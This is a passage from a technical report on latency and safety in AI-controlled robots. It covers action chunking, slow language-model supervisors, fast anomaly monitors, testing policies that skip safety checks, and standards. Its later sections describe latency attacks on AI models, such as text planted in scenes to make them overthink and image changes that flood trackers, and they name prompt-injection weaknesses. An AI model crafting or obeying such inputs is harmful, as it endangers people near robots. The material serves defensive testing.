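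According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), the problem gets worse with larger models and with tasks that need more frequent commands. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that language models have reached trillions of parameters, but most leading robot models have only about 5 to 14 billion because they have to run in real time on affordable hardware.

### Moving while the next answer is on its way

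VLA models cover the gap with action chunks. π0.5, a successor to π0, outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out 25 of them, then stops and waits for the next chunk. The pauses waste time and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

Asynchronous execution avoids the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, as Magnino and colleagues' planner does. But the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the old chunk takes the robot's hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two could send the hand straight into the obstacle.

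Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

1. After the robot has carried out a set number of actions, the model starts computing a new chunk from the latest image. The software predicts that this will take $d$ control steps, the longest delay it has recently recorded.
2. The robot will carry out the next $d$ actions of the old chunk in any case, so the software treats them as frozen.
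3. At each refinement step, the software pushes the new chunk towards the old one. It pushes hardest on the frozen actions and less on later ones, which the new image may give the model a reason to change.
4. The new chunk takes over as soon as it is ready.

If a chunk has $H$ actions and a new computation starts every $s$ steps, the weight on action $i$ between the frozen part and the end of the old chunk is

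$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With $H=16$, $s=5$ and $d=4$, actions 0 to 3 have a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.71 for action 4 to 0.19 for action 7 and 0.01 for action 10. The last five actions have a weight of 0 because the old chunk does not extend that far.

The method works only if the old chunk lasts until the new one arrives. With 50 actions per chunk and a new computation every 25 steps, the robot runs out of commands if the new chunk takes more than half a second to arrive, for instance because the network connection fails. The robot then needs a fallback, like any controller that misses its deadline.

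*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) refines the method by training the model to continue from the frozen actions, instead of correcting each chunk as the model generates it. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), another refinement, measured about 170 milliseconds for one pass through its model and added idle time so that every delay in its main experiments lasted 266.7 milliseconds. The fixed delay makes methods easier to compare, but a robot in use must handle varying delays.

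### What the delay experiments measured

Black and colleagues first simulated 12 tasks that involve movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. As they raised the delay from zero to four steps, real-time chunking kept more of its success rate than the other methods.

They then used π0.5 to control a robot with two arms on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The model took 97 milliseconds per chunk with real-time chunking and 76 without it, plus 10 to 20 for the network. The researchers also added 100 or 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant data centre. As the delay grew, throughput (the share of a task completed divided by the time taken) fell steadily with the stop-and-wait method but did not fall with real-time chunking.

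Two other methods, which average overlapping chunks, could not run at all with the added delay. They made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop, which needs no information about the task.

Steady throughput does not mean that the robot reacts quickly. As in the last-but-one section, the longest reaction time is the wait for the next computation to start, here $s$ steps, plus the computation itself, $d$ steps. With steps of 20 milliseconds, this comes to:

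| Computing delay $d$ | New computation every 25 steps | New computation as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (no added delay) | 0.62 s | 0.24 s |
| 11 steps (100 ms added) | 0.72 s | 0.44 s |
| 16 steps (200 ms added) | 0.82 s | 0.64 s |

A person's hand moving at 1 m/s covers between 24 and 82 cm in these times. None of the six tasks required the robot to avoid something that moved into its path, so the experiments could not show the effect of slower reactions. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as requiring only that the next action is always available, and distinguishes this from how quickly the robot responds to a change.

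### A slow model above a fast controller

Some developers split the work between two networks. In the designs that Black and colleagues describe, a large "System 2" network plans at a low frequency and a small "System 1" network generates the movements. System 1 can react between System 2's plans, but it has to stay small, and the two networks need their own training method.

In 2026, researchers also used general-purpose language models as the slow component. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) combines OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra with a fast "System 0" controller for a humanoid robot's locomotion. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

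These models are still slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, attributes the long gaps between commands to internet speeds and the models' thinking time, and expects that both limitations can be overcome. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models rank first and second in an index of robot performance. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best of them fully succeeds only one time in ten and takes about 30 minutes per completed task.

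Playground calculates that the 30 minutes per success could fall to about three within a year if progress continues at its recent pace. This projection assumes only that the model fails less often. The robot succeeds once in ten attempts, so each attempt already takes about three minutes, and the projected robot would complete more tasks without reacting any faster.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task, followed by ten scored episodes in new scenes, for which it could keep its notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. No model got any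 laundry into the washing machine.

Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package in every navigation episode, which is the closest thing to a safety result. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the simulation paused while a model was thinking. If it did, the test left out the main danger of slow reasoning. If it kept running, a robot that stood still while the model thought would not have hit a stationary package, but a person or a forklift could have hit the robot.

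*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the model could often raise its success rate in simulation by taking more steps. This was much harder on real robots because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

Safety checks can go at several points in a system that pairs a slow model with a fast one. Li and colleagues divide protections during operation into guardrails on decisions, runtime monitors and physical fail-safes. A guardrail can reject an instruction from the slow model, such as to carry a knife towards a person, before the fast controller receives it. A monitor checks the movement as it happens. A fail-safe, such as the protective stop in Black and colleagues' experiments, acts directly on the motors. If the only check is in the slow model, the fast controller may keep following an old instruction for seconds after it has become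 dangerous.

### When the diagnosis takes longer than the collision

Li and colleagues note that, in robots run by large vision-language models, a safety check that takes time to compute can produce the correct decision too late for the robot to act on it.

Monitors built on vision-language models use multi-step reasoning on recent images to detect whether a task is going wrong, which takes several seconds. If such a monitor checks once per second and takes three seconds to answer, an alarm can come four seconds after the danger appears. Suppose a person puts a hand 20 cm in front of a robot arm that can brake at 2.5 m/s². By the stopping formula in the first section, with a four-second delay the arm can avoid the hand only if it was moving at no more than about 5 cm/s. If the alarm came after 0.1 seconds, the arm could avoid the hand at speeds up to 78 cm/s.

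Making the robot wait for approval before each action avoids a late alarm, but the approval is based on an image that is three seconds old, and the robot spends most of its time standing still. A robot that is balancing or holding a swinging load may not be able to wait safely.

### A monitor that answers within 100 milliseconds

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, built a much faster monitor by having it check only how closely the movement resembles successful demonstrations of the same task, rather than reason about what is happening.

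The monitor follows points on the objects that the robot handles, and also receives the robot's joint positions, the state of its gripper and a code for the task. A normalizing flow, a network that can calculate how probable an observation is, then gives the anomaly score

$$-\log p(x \mid s, \tau),$$

where $x$ stands for the recent positions of the points, $s$ for the robot's state and $\tau$ for the task. A ball that stays on the table while the gripper moves towards the drawer is improbable, so its score is high. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit calculated from further successful demonstrations. On a consumer graphics card, it detects an anomaly within 100 milliseconds.

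Zhou and colleagues compared the monitor in simulation with FailDetect, an earlier fast monitor, and with three large models that examined the scene once per second. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong destination | Average |
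|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| FailDetect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |

RC-NF was fast and also the most accurate in every category, so in this test speed did not require giving up accuracy. But its lead over GPT-5 was small in the first two categories. The large gap in the third comes from variations of a single task, putting a book in the correct compartment, and RC-NF had been trained on demonstrations of the correct movement. The large models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate on such scenes.

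AUC does not depend on where the alarm limit is set, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It can be roughly converted to a detection rate by assuming that the scores of normal and abnormal moments follow bell curves of equal width. A limit that flags 5% of normal moments would then catch about 67% of abnormal moments at an AUC of 0.931, and about 43% at GPT-5's AUC of 0.850. A failure that lasts for many moments gives the monitor several chances to catch it, but each missed moment delays the alarm.

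On the real robot, Zhou and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of the calibration scores would exceed it. If each score covers a whole run, about one successful run in 20 would raise a false alarm. If each score is a single reading and the monitor takes ten readings per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The real-robot trials used π0 to put a ball in a drawer. When someone closed the drawer midway, π0 alone carried on and failed. With RC-NF, the robot paused and alerted a human or a language model, which planned to reopen the drawer first. When the ball ended up back on the table, the alarm made the arm return towards its starting position and try again. These trials show that the alarm can work on a real robot, but they give no success rates.

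RC-NF also does not check for collisions. It tracks the objects involved in the task, so a hand that enters the robot's path without touching the robot or the ball might not change the score. Returning the robot to its starting position is safe only if nobody is in the way.

Reaction time also depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only triggers the VLA model to generate a new chunk, the robot carries out the frozen actions first, which takes another 0.12 to 0.32 seconds in Black and colleagues' experiments. An alarm that directly pauses the motors avoids this delay.

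### What more reasoning can add

A monitor that only recognises unusual movement will miss some dangers. For example, a robot might carry a pan of hot oil past a child with the same movements it learned in an empty kitchen. A language model has a better chance of recognising that the oil is hot and a child is nearby. RC-NF also learned from 50 demonstrations of each simulated task, while a language model can at least try to judge a task that nobody has demonstrated. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the model deliberately moved the camera to get the views it needed, and the same ability could help it look for hazards.

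Reasoning is most useful for dangers the robot can foresee. The oil is in the pan before the robot lifts it, so a model that needs ten seconds to recognise the risk can still prevent the accident. Even RC-NF relies on slow reasoning at this stage, since in the real-world trials Gemini 2.5 Pro located the objects in the first image before the fast monitor took over.

The case for a separate fast check is stronger for sudden dangers, and not only because of its speed. Li and colleagues point out that a robot inherits its language model's known weaknesses, such as vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in the input, and that manipulated images can mislead the visual encoder. A monitor built on a similar model may fail on the same image, and even RC-NF shares a camera with π0. A distance sensor that can stop the motors by itself is not vulnerable to hidden instructions or manipulated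 images.

Direct evidence on how reasoning time affects physical safety is limited. Black and colleagues varied the delay but measured throughput. Zhou and colleagues compared slow and fast monitors by how well they recognised anomalies, not by how many collisions they prevented. The closest experiment is the simulated pedestrian test of the D3 driving software, in which a deadline could be too short as well as too long. However, the detectors in that test were much faster than a language model that reasons for seconds.

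The two kinds of check can work together if the slow model is only allowed to add restrictions. It could lower the robot's speed limit near a child or block the robot from lifting the pan, but it could not cancel a stop triggered by the fast check. The robot would also need a cautious speed limit from the start, because it may be moving while the slow model is assessing whether the scene is dangerous.

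## Testing a policy that chooses its own computation

A robot with a fixed program runs the same safety checks in every test. If a policy chooses which checks run and for how long, the computation being tested changes from moment to moment. Engineers can then know how well each check works and still not know how safe the robot is, because its safety also depends on when the policy skips a check.

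### Why good average results can mislead

Suppose a collision check misses 1% of hazardous paths, and the policy skips the check on a share $s$ of the hazardous paths. The robot then misses a share

$$s + 0.01(1-s)$$

of its hazards. If the policy skips the check on 2% of hazardous paths, the robot misses about 3% of them. If it skips the check on half, the robot misses 50.5%. The share of all checks that the policy skips, which is the figure most papers report, does not appear in the formula. Two policies that each skip 80% of all checks save the same computing time, but one may skip almost no hazardous paths and the other most of them.

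Success rates can hide this difference because hazards are rare. Suppose a policy always skips the check in front of a glass door, so the robot always hits the door. If one run in 500 includes a glass door, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 test runs will include one, in which case the policy gets a perfect score.

The policy also affects which situations the robot gets into, since a robot that plans for longer takes different routes from one that replans constantly. Clean test runs from before retraining are therefore weak evidence about the retrained policy, even if the checks have not changed.

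### A test plan

A natural baseline is a version of the robot that runs every check. Testers run both versions from the same starting state, with the same obstacles and random numbers, and study the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, both versions fail five times, only the robot with the policy fails nine times, and only the always-checking robot fails once. If the two sets of runs were unrelated, the totals of 14 and six failures could be chance, since equally safe robots would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. With paired runs, they would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to one only about 2% of the time.

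Testers should compare the policy with two versions of a robot that runs every check. In the first, each check takes as long as it does on the robot's own computer. This comparison shows whether skipping checks makes the robot safer or less safe overall, because a robot that runs every check may react too late. In the second, the simulator supplies each result instantly, so the comparison isolates the hazards that the robot misses by skipping checks.

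Once the two robots act differently, they visit different states, and later differences are hard to interpret. Testers can also record every state in which the policy skipped a check and run the check on those records after the run, so that it doesn't take processor time from the robot. Each action that the check would have rejected deserves investigation, even if the robot hit nothing.

As the tests of the risk alarm showed, a robot can reach its goal and still break safety rules. Better measures than reaching the goal include the smallest distance to an obstacle, the speed of any impact, and the time the robot spends outside its invariant set. Testers should also record the longest series of skipped checks. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can usually check again in the next, but a policy that skips the next ten images delays that second check.

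For timing, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each task's slack (the time left between its completion and its deadline), consecutive missed deadlines, and the time the system takes to recover. Slack is useful because it shrinks before any deadline is missed. A test with no misses is much less reassuring if the smallest slack was 1 millisecond than if it was 30.

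Testers also have to cause delays on purpose. They can run other programs on the same processor, hold back sensor data or cut the network connection, increasing the delay in steps until the robot breaks a safety limit. The robot in the first section, which sees 1.6 m ahead and drives at 2 m/s, should tolerate a delay of 0.3 seconds. If it hits the obstacle at only 0.2 seconds, the calculation is incomplete. A delay at a random moment rarely coincides with a hazard, so some tests should start the delay just as an obstacle appears. In simulation, the surroundings have to keep moving while the software computes.

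Finally, the tests need to include conditions that were absent from training, such as faster obstacles, a wet floor or a slower processor. The amount of computation the policy uses in these conditions can reveal a problem even if no run fails. If the policy skips more checks as conditions become less familiar, it is probably misclassifying unfamiliar scenes as easy.

### Testing metareasoning on ground robots

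The first edition of *Metareasoning for Robots* (Herrmann, 2023) covers the design of metareasoning policies, and its last chapter is about testing them. The second edition, published in January 2026, treats metareasoning as a way to improve the whole robot rather than one component. That is a good reason to test the whole robot too, since a policy can speed up a planner without making the robot any better at its task.

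In the talk *Metareasoning for Autonomous Systems*, Herrmann (2023) describes two applications. One lets a ground robot recover when its path planning fails. The other lets a team of robots change how it collaborates when communication gets better or worse, which shortens search missions.

Molnar (2024) tested the recovery approach in simulation for a master's thesis that Herrmann supervised, *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*. Some of its monitors check whether the robot has moved far enough from its last milestone. If it hasn't, the software stops the planners, carries out a recovery step, and restarts the same planners or starts different ones. Molnar compared these policies with fixed combinations of planners on two courses, one among buildings and one that continues into a forest.

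The tests measured how close the robot got to its final goal. Some policies brought it significantly closer than a fixed combination of planners did, while others left it significantly farther away. Metareasoning can therefore make a robot perform worse, and detecting this requires a comparison with fixed planners. With so many combinations of policies, planners and courses, a few apparent effects could be due to chance.

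Distance to the goal is a poor measure of safety. In one example from the thesis, the path was planned as if a tree were not solid, so the robot drove into it and got stuck. A policy that frees the robot improves its score, even though the collision has already happened. A safety test would count the collision and record what the robot does while its planners are switched off.

### How many runs are enough

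If runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3%. A robot with a higher failure rate would complete 100 clean runs less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million clean runs. At one minute per run, that is 5.7 years on one simulator, or about two days on 1,000.

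Each failure raises the bound:

| Failures in $n$ runs | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 9,200 |

The learned planning budget failed in four of 300 navigation episodes, so its observed failure rate is 1.3%, and the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3%. A policy that completed 100 runs without a failure would have the same upper bound.

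These bounds require testers to choose the number of runs in advance. If they stop when the results look good, or fix a fault and keep the earlier clean runs, the true failure rate may be higher than the bound. The runs also have to be independent samples of the conditions the robot will face. Suppose 1,000 clean runs use only ten maps, and the policy fails either always or never on a given map. The test then amounts to ten samples, and the policy could still fail on up to 26% of all maps.

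Testing hazardous cases directly can reduce the number of runs needed. In the first section's example, one path in 10,000 is hazardous, the check catches 99% of hazardous paths, and the robot may follow at most one hazardous path in 100,000. By the formula for missed hazards, the policy meets this limit if it skips the check on no more than 9% of hazardous paths. About 32 hazardous paths are enough to show this with 95% confidence, provided the policy runs the check on every one of them. Random testing would need more than 300,000 paths to include that many. Direct testing works only if the chosen hazards resemble those the robot will meet, and if the figures of one in 10,000 and 99% are correct.

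### Simulation, importance sampling and searches for failures

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical, but a fault in the simulator can affect all of them. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, by Müller, Jung and colleagues, reviews 40 papers on the safety of autonomous systems and lists what each assumes. For example, a method by Pecka and colleagues uses a physics simulator to certify that a learned policy is safe, and assumes that an unsafe policy never passes in simulation. For a policy that chooses its computation, the simulator would have to model computation delays conservatively, as well as physics.

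The review also describes a method by Ezekiel and Lomuscio that injects faults into a model of a system and checks whether its specification still holds. The faults make a value random, stuck or inverted. Testers of an adaptive robot would have to add another kind of fault, in which a correct value arrives late.

Importance sampling makes a rare condition common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 moves faster than 4 m/s, and a policy fails in 1% of encounters with these obstacles but never with slower ones. Its failure rate is one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary encounters would almost certainly include no failures. If the tester makes half of the obstacles fast, 10,000 encounters produce about 50 failures. Fast obstacles are now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of one. The estimated rate is

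$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000001,$$

with a random error of about 14%.

The tester has to know how common fast obstacles are. If the real share is one in 1,000, the failure rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also depends on slower obstacles causing no failures. The simulation included about 5,000 slower obstacles without a failure, but that only supports an upper bound of 0.06% on their failure rate, which is 600 times the estimated rate.

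A search for failures uses an optimiser, for example to repeatedly adjust an obstacle's path so that it comes closer to the robot. The search should also be able to change when the obstacle turns. If the robot commits to each plan for 0.9 seconds, an obstacle that turns at a random moment has only about a 6% chance of turning in the first 0.05 seconds of a commitment. A search can find that interval and test it repeatedly.

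One realistic failure shows that the policy needs work, but not how often it fails. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search may have used a score that doesn't reflect the danger. For instance, a search that only minimises the distance to obstacles could miss a case where the robot is far from a wall but moving too fast to stop in time.

### Inputs built to slow a system down

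A policy that computes more in difficult scenes saves time on average, but anyone who can make a scene look difficult can slow the robot down. Researchers call this a latency attack. The robot's decisions may stay correct, so a test that scores only the decisions may not detect the attack.

In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed text in road scenes that led vision-language models to reason at unusual length. Across three models, the strongest text made a response take up to 6.96 times as long. Printed text made a response take up to 4.74 times as long.

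Their main measure was delay rather than collisions, but such delays could easily use up a robot's safety margin. The first section described a robot with a 4 m range that drives at no more than 0.35 m/s because each answer takes about 3 seconds. If its model slowed down by a factor of 4.74, one answer would take 14 seconds, and the robot would travel 5 m before receiving it.

Similar attacks exist for reasoning models outside robotics. Longer reasoning raises both cost and running time (*OverThink*, 2025). Gu and colleagues report that the OverThink attack adds distracting problems to public material that a model consults, and that it increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct in context. ReasoningBomb made models produce six to seven times as many tokens (pieces of text) as ordinary requests did, and it evaded the detectors it was tested against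 at least 98% of the time.

Attacks on perception often add false objects. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) used detectors that take the same time for every image, followed by a tracker, which links detections of the same object across images. Altered images left the detector's running time unchanged but produced false detections that slowed the tracker. When the changes were too small for a person to notice, total time with a standard tracker rose by 9–47%, and every result met the 33-millisecond deadline. In the worst case of a stress test with changes up to four times as large, total time rose by a factor of 13.54 and every result was late. The attack requires full knowledge of the detector.

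Capping the number of detections passed to the tracker almost removed the slowdown caused by the smaller image changes. But with one detector, the cap that worked best let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered images, so a defence against late results can cause the system to miss hazards.

An earlier attack, SlowTrack, slowed a tracker by an average factor of 453.8 but the whole camera system by only 28.4. Gu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. If one stage normally takes a share $f$ of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor $A$, the total time grows by a factor of

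$$1 + f(A-1).$$

SlowTrack's two figures are consistent with a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the total time. The same model gives the slowdown a system can withstand. If the total is normally 40 milliseconds and the deadline is 100 milliseconds, an attack on a stage that takes 10% of the total must slow that stage by a factor of more than 16 to cause a miss. For a stage that takes 50%, a factor of just over 4 is enough. In SlowTrack's simulated driving tests, about 95% of vehicles crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

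Some published attacks may be less practical than they appear. According to the survey, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on the step in which a detector removes duplicate detections. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector. They also calculated that, if this step runs on a graphics processor, the attacks cannot produce enough false detections to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They tested only one family of detectors and did not test SlowTrack, which targets the tracker.

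The most direct defence is a software-enforced limit on work, such as a maximum number of tokens. An instruction to reason briefly is weaker, because the model may not follow it. The limit also has to apply before the expensive step. For example, one common detector limits how many detections it returns only after removing duplicates, so the limit does not speed up duplicate removal. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes a subtler option, which uses a model's attention patterns to recognise excessive or repetitive reasoning and intervene. It also notes that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, so stopping early may sometimes not make the answer any less accurate.

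With a limit, the robot gets an incomplete answer instead of a late one, so it needs a fallback. If the fallback is to stop, an attacker can trigger it. Gu and colleagues describe another group's study in which short spoken phrases that sounded like safety instructions made robots halt in up to 98.3% of cases. A halt is usually better than a collision, though it may not be on a motorway.

Latency attacks make a system compute more, but an attacker could also make a dangerous scene look easy, so that the policy skips a check or stops planning early. Timing records would not reveal such an attack, because every computation would finish on time. Testers should therefore search for small input changes that make the policy skip a check it would otherwise run. A gate that overrides unsafe skips, like the one in the cruise control, limits this danger, provided the attacker cannot also falsify the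 gate's measurements.

### What the safety standards ask

Traditional safety standards for cars, such as ISO 26262, deal mainly with faults like hardware failures and software errors. When a policy skips a check as designed, that is not a fault in this sense, and neither was the braking delay that Uber's designers intended in the software involved in the Tempe crash. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the same point about AI components, which can perform too poorly for a task without having a fault.

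ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers this gap. It addresses hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or shortfalls in the system's performance. Developers have to identify these insufficiencies, including those of planning algorithms, and the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. They then evaluate known and unknown scenarios, and continue to monitor for problems once the vehicles are in use.

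A triggering condition for a policy that skips checks might be low sun that makes a pedestrian hard to distinguish from the road, so the scene looks empty. For a policy that sets deadlines, it might be a crowded street that slows perception. Testers can inject such conditions, which is one of the verification methods ISO lists.

The standard also calls for an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour or one accident in a given distance. If the limit is one accident per million kilometres, the $3/n$ rule implies that road testing alone would have to cover about 3 million kilometres without an accident.

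ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on vehicles to ISO/SAE 21434. A sign designed to slow a car's software would come under ISO/SAE 21434, while an ordinary billboard with the same effect would come under ISO 21448. The software responds to both in the same way, so one set of delay tests can support both analyses. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles in series production, but developers of other robots can use the same method.

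UL 4600 is broader and covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties to a particular use and environment. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that highly automated vehicles need a safety case in addition to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

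UL 4600 sets out topics that the safety case must address and requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log, but it does not prescribe a design process. Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit after the Tempe crash, told Mobility Engineering that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Developers can therefore skip a check, but they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

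An independent assessor must then review the safety case. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team check its technical content. If those experts accept a wrong assumption about a skipped check, the assessor may not catch it.

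### Arguing that a check may be skipped

A safety case for skipping a check (also called an assurance case) should not depend on how much computing time the skip saves. It has to show that the robot stays safe without the check, or that the added risk fits within a stated limit. For the adaptive cruise control described earlier, it might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
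|---|---|---|
| A permitted skip cannot take the car out of its invariant set | Mathematical proof | An error in the proof or its implementation |
| Disturbances, braking and sensor errors stay within the assumed bounds | Track tests and records from use | Ice, worn brakes or a different sensor |
| The monitor and, when needed, the controller finish in time | Timing analysis and tests under heavy load | New software on the same processor |
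| If an assumption fails, a fallback takes over in time | Tests with injected faults | A fault that also disables the fallback |

The last column is the most likely to be missing. The engineers had a reason for leaving out Ariane's checks, but there was no record that a new trajectory would invalidate it. Each entry in that column needs someone who will hear about the change and reopen the argument and, where possible, a runtime monitor. For example, a car can measure its computing times and braking, and stop skipping computation if they leave the assumed range.

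A learned policy without a hard gate needs a statistical safety argument. Its developers have to estimate how often hazards occur, how often the policy skips the check when a hazard is present, and how often skipping it leads to harm. Each estimate needs an upper bound, and the argument holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Such an argument is possible for a robot that carries boxes through one warehouse at walking speed, but much harder for a car on public roads, where the acceptable accident rate is far lower and conditions vary far more.

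### Proof and testing

A proof covers every case within its model, including cases nobody thought to test, but the model may leave out something important. Müller and colleagues describe a proof about traffic circles in which the road is flat and the car has exact data on the position and speed of every other road user. Testing uses the real system, with its worn brakes and busy processor, but covers only the sampled cases.

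Proof and testing can also check each other. Runs with and without the risk alarm matched in all 1,968 pairs tested. That result alone would still allow a mismatch in up to about 0.15% of runs. Given the theorem, the matches are mainly evidence that the program does what the proof describes. A mismatch would have pointed to an error in the code or a false assumption in the proof.

The most efficient way to test a policy that skips checks is usually to prove that its rule for skipping them is safe and to test the numbers the proof relies on. Accidents are rare, but testers can measure braking distances, sensor errors and computing times thousands of times. They can also create the worst conditions they expect, such as a wet floor and a fully loaded processor, instead of waiting for them to occur together.

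A policy in use can take longer over a computation than it ever did in testing. If a tester times 10,000 computations and conditions stay the same, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 10,000 will take longer than all of them. At ten computations per second, the next 10,000 take about 17 minutes. Gu and colleagues add that a limit derived from ordinary inputs is unsafe if an attacker can influence the running time.

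The robot should therefore execute a stored safe command whenever a computation exceeds its time limit, as in Black-Box Simplex. Testers can check this by making a computation run forever while the robot drives towards an obstacle.
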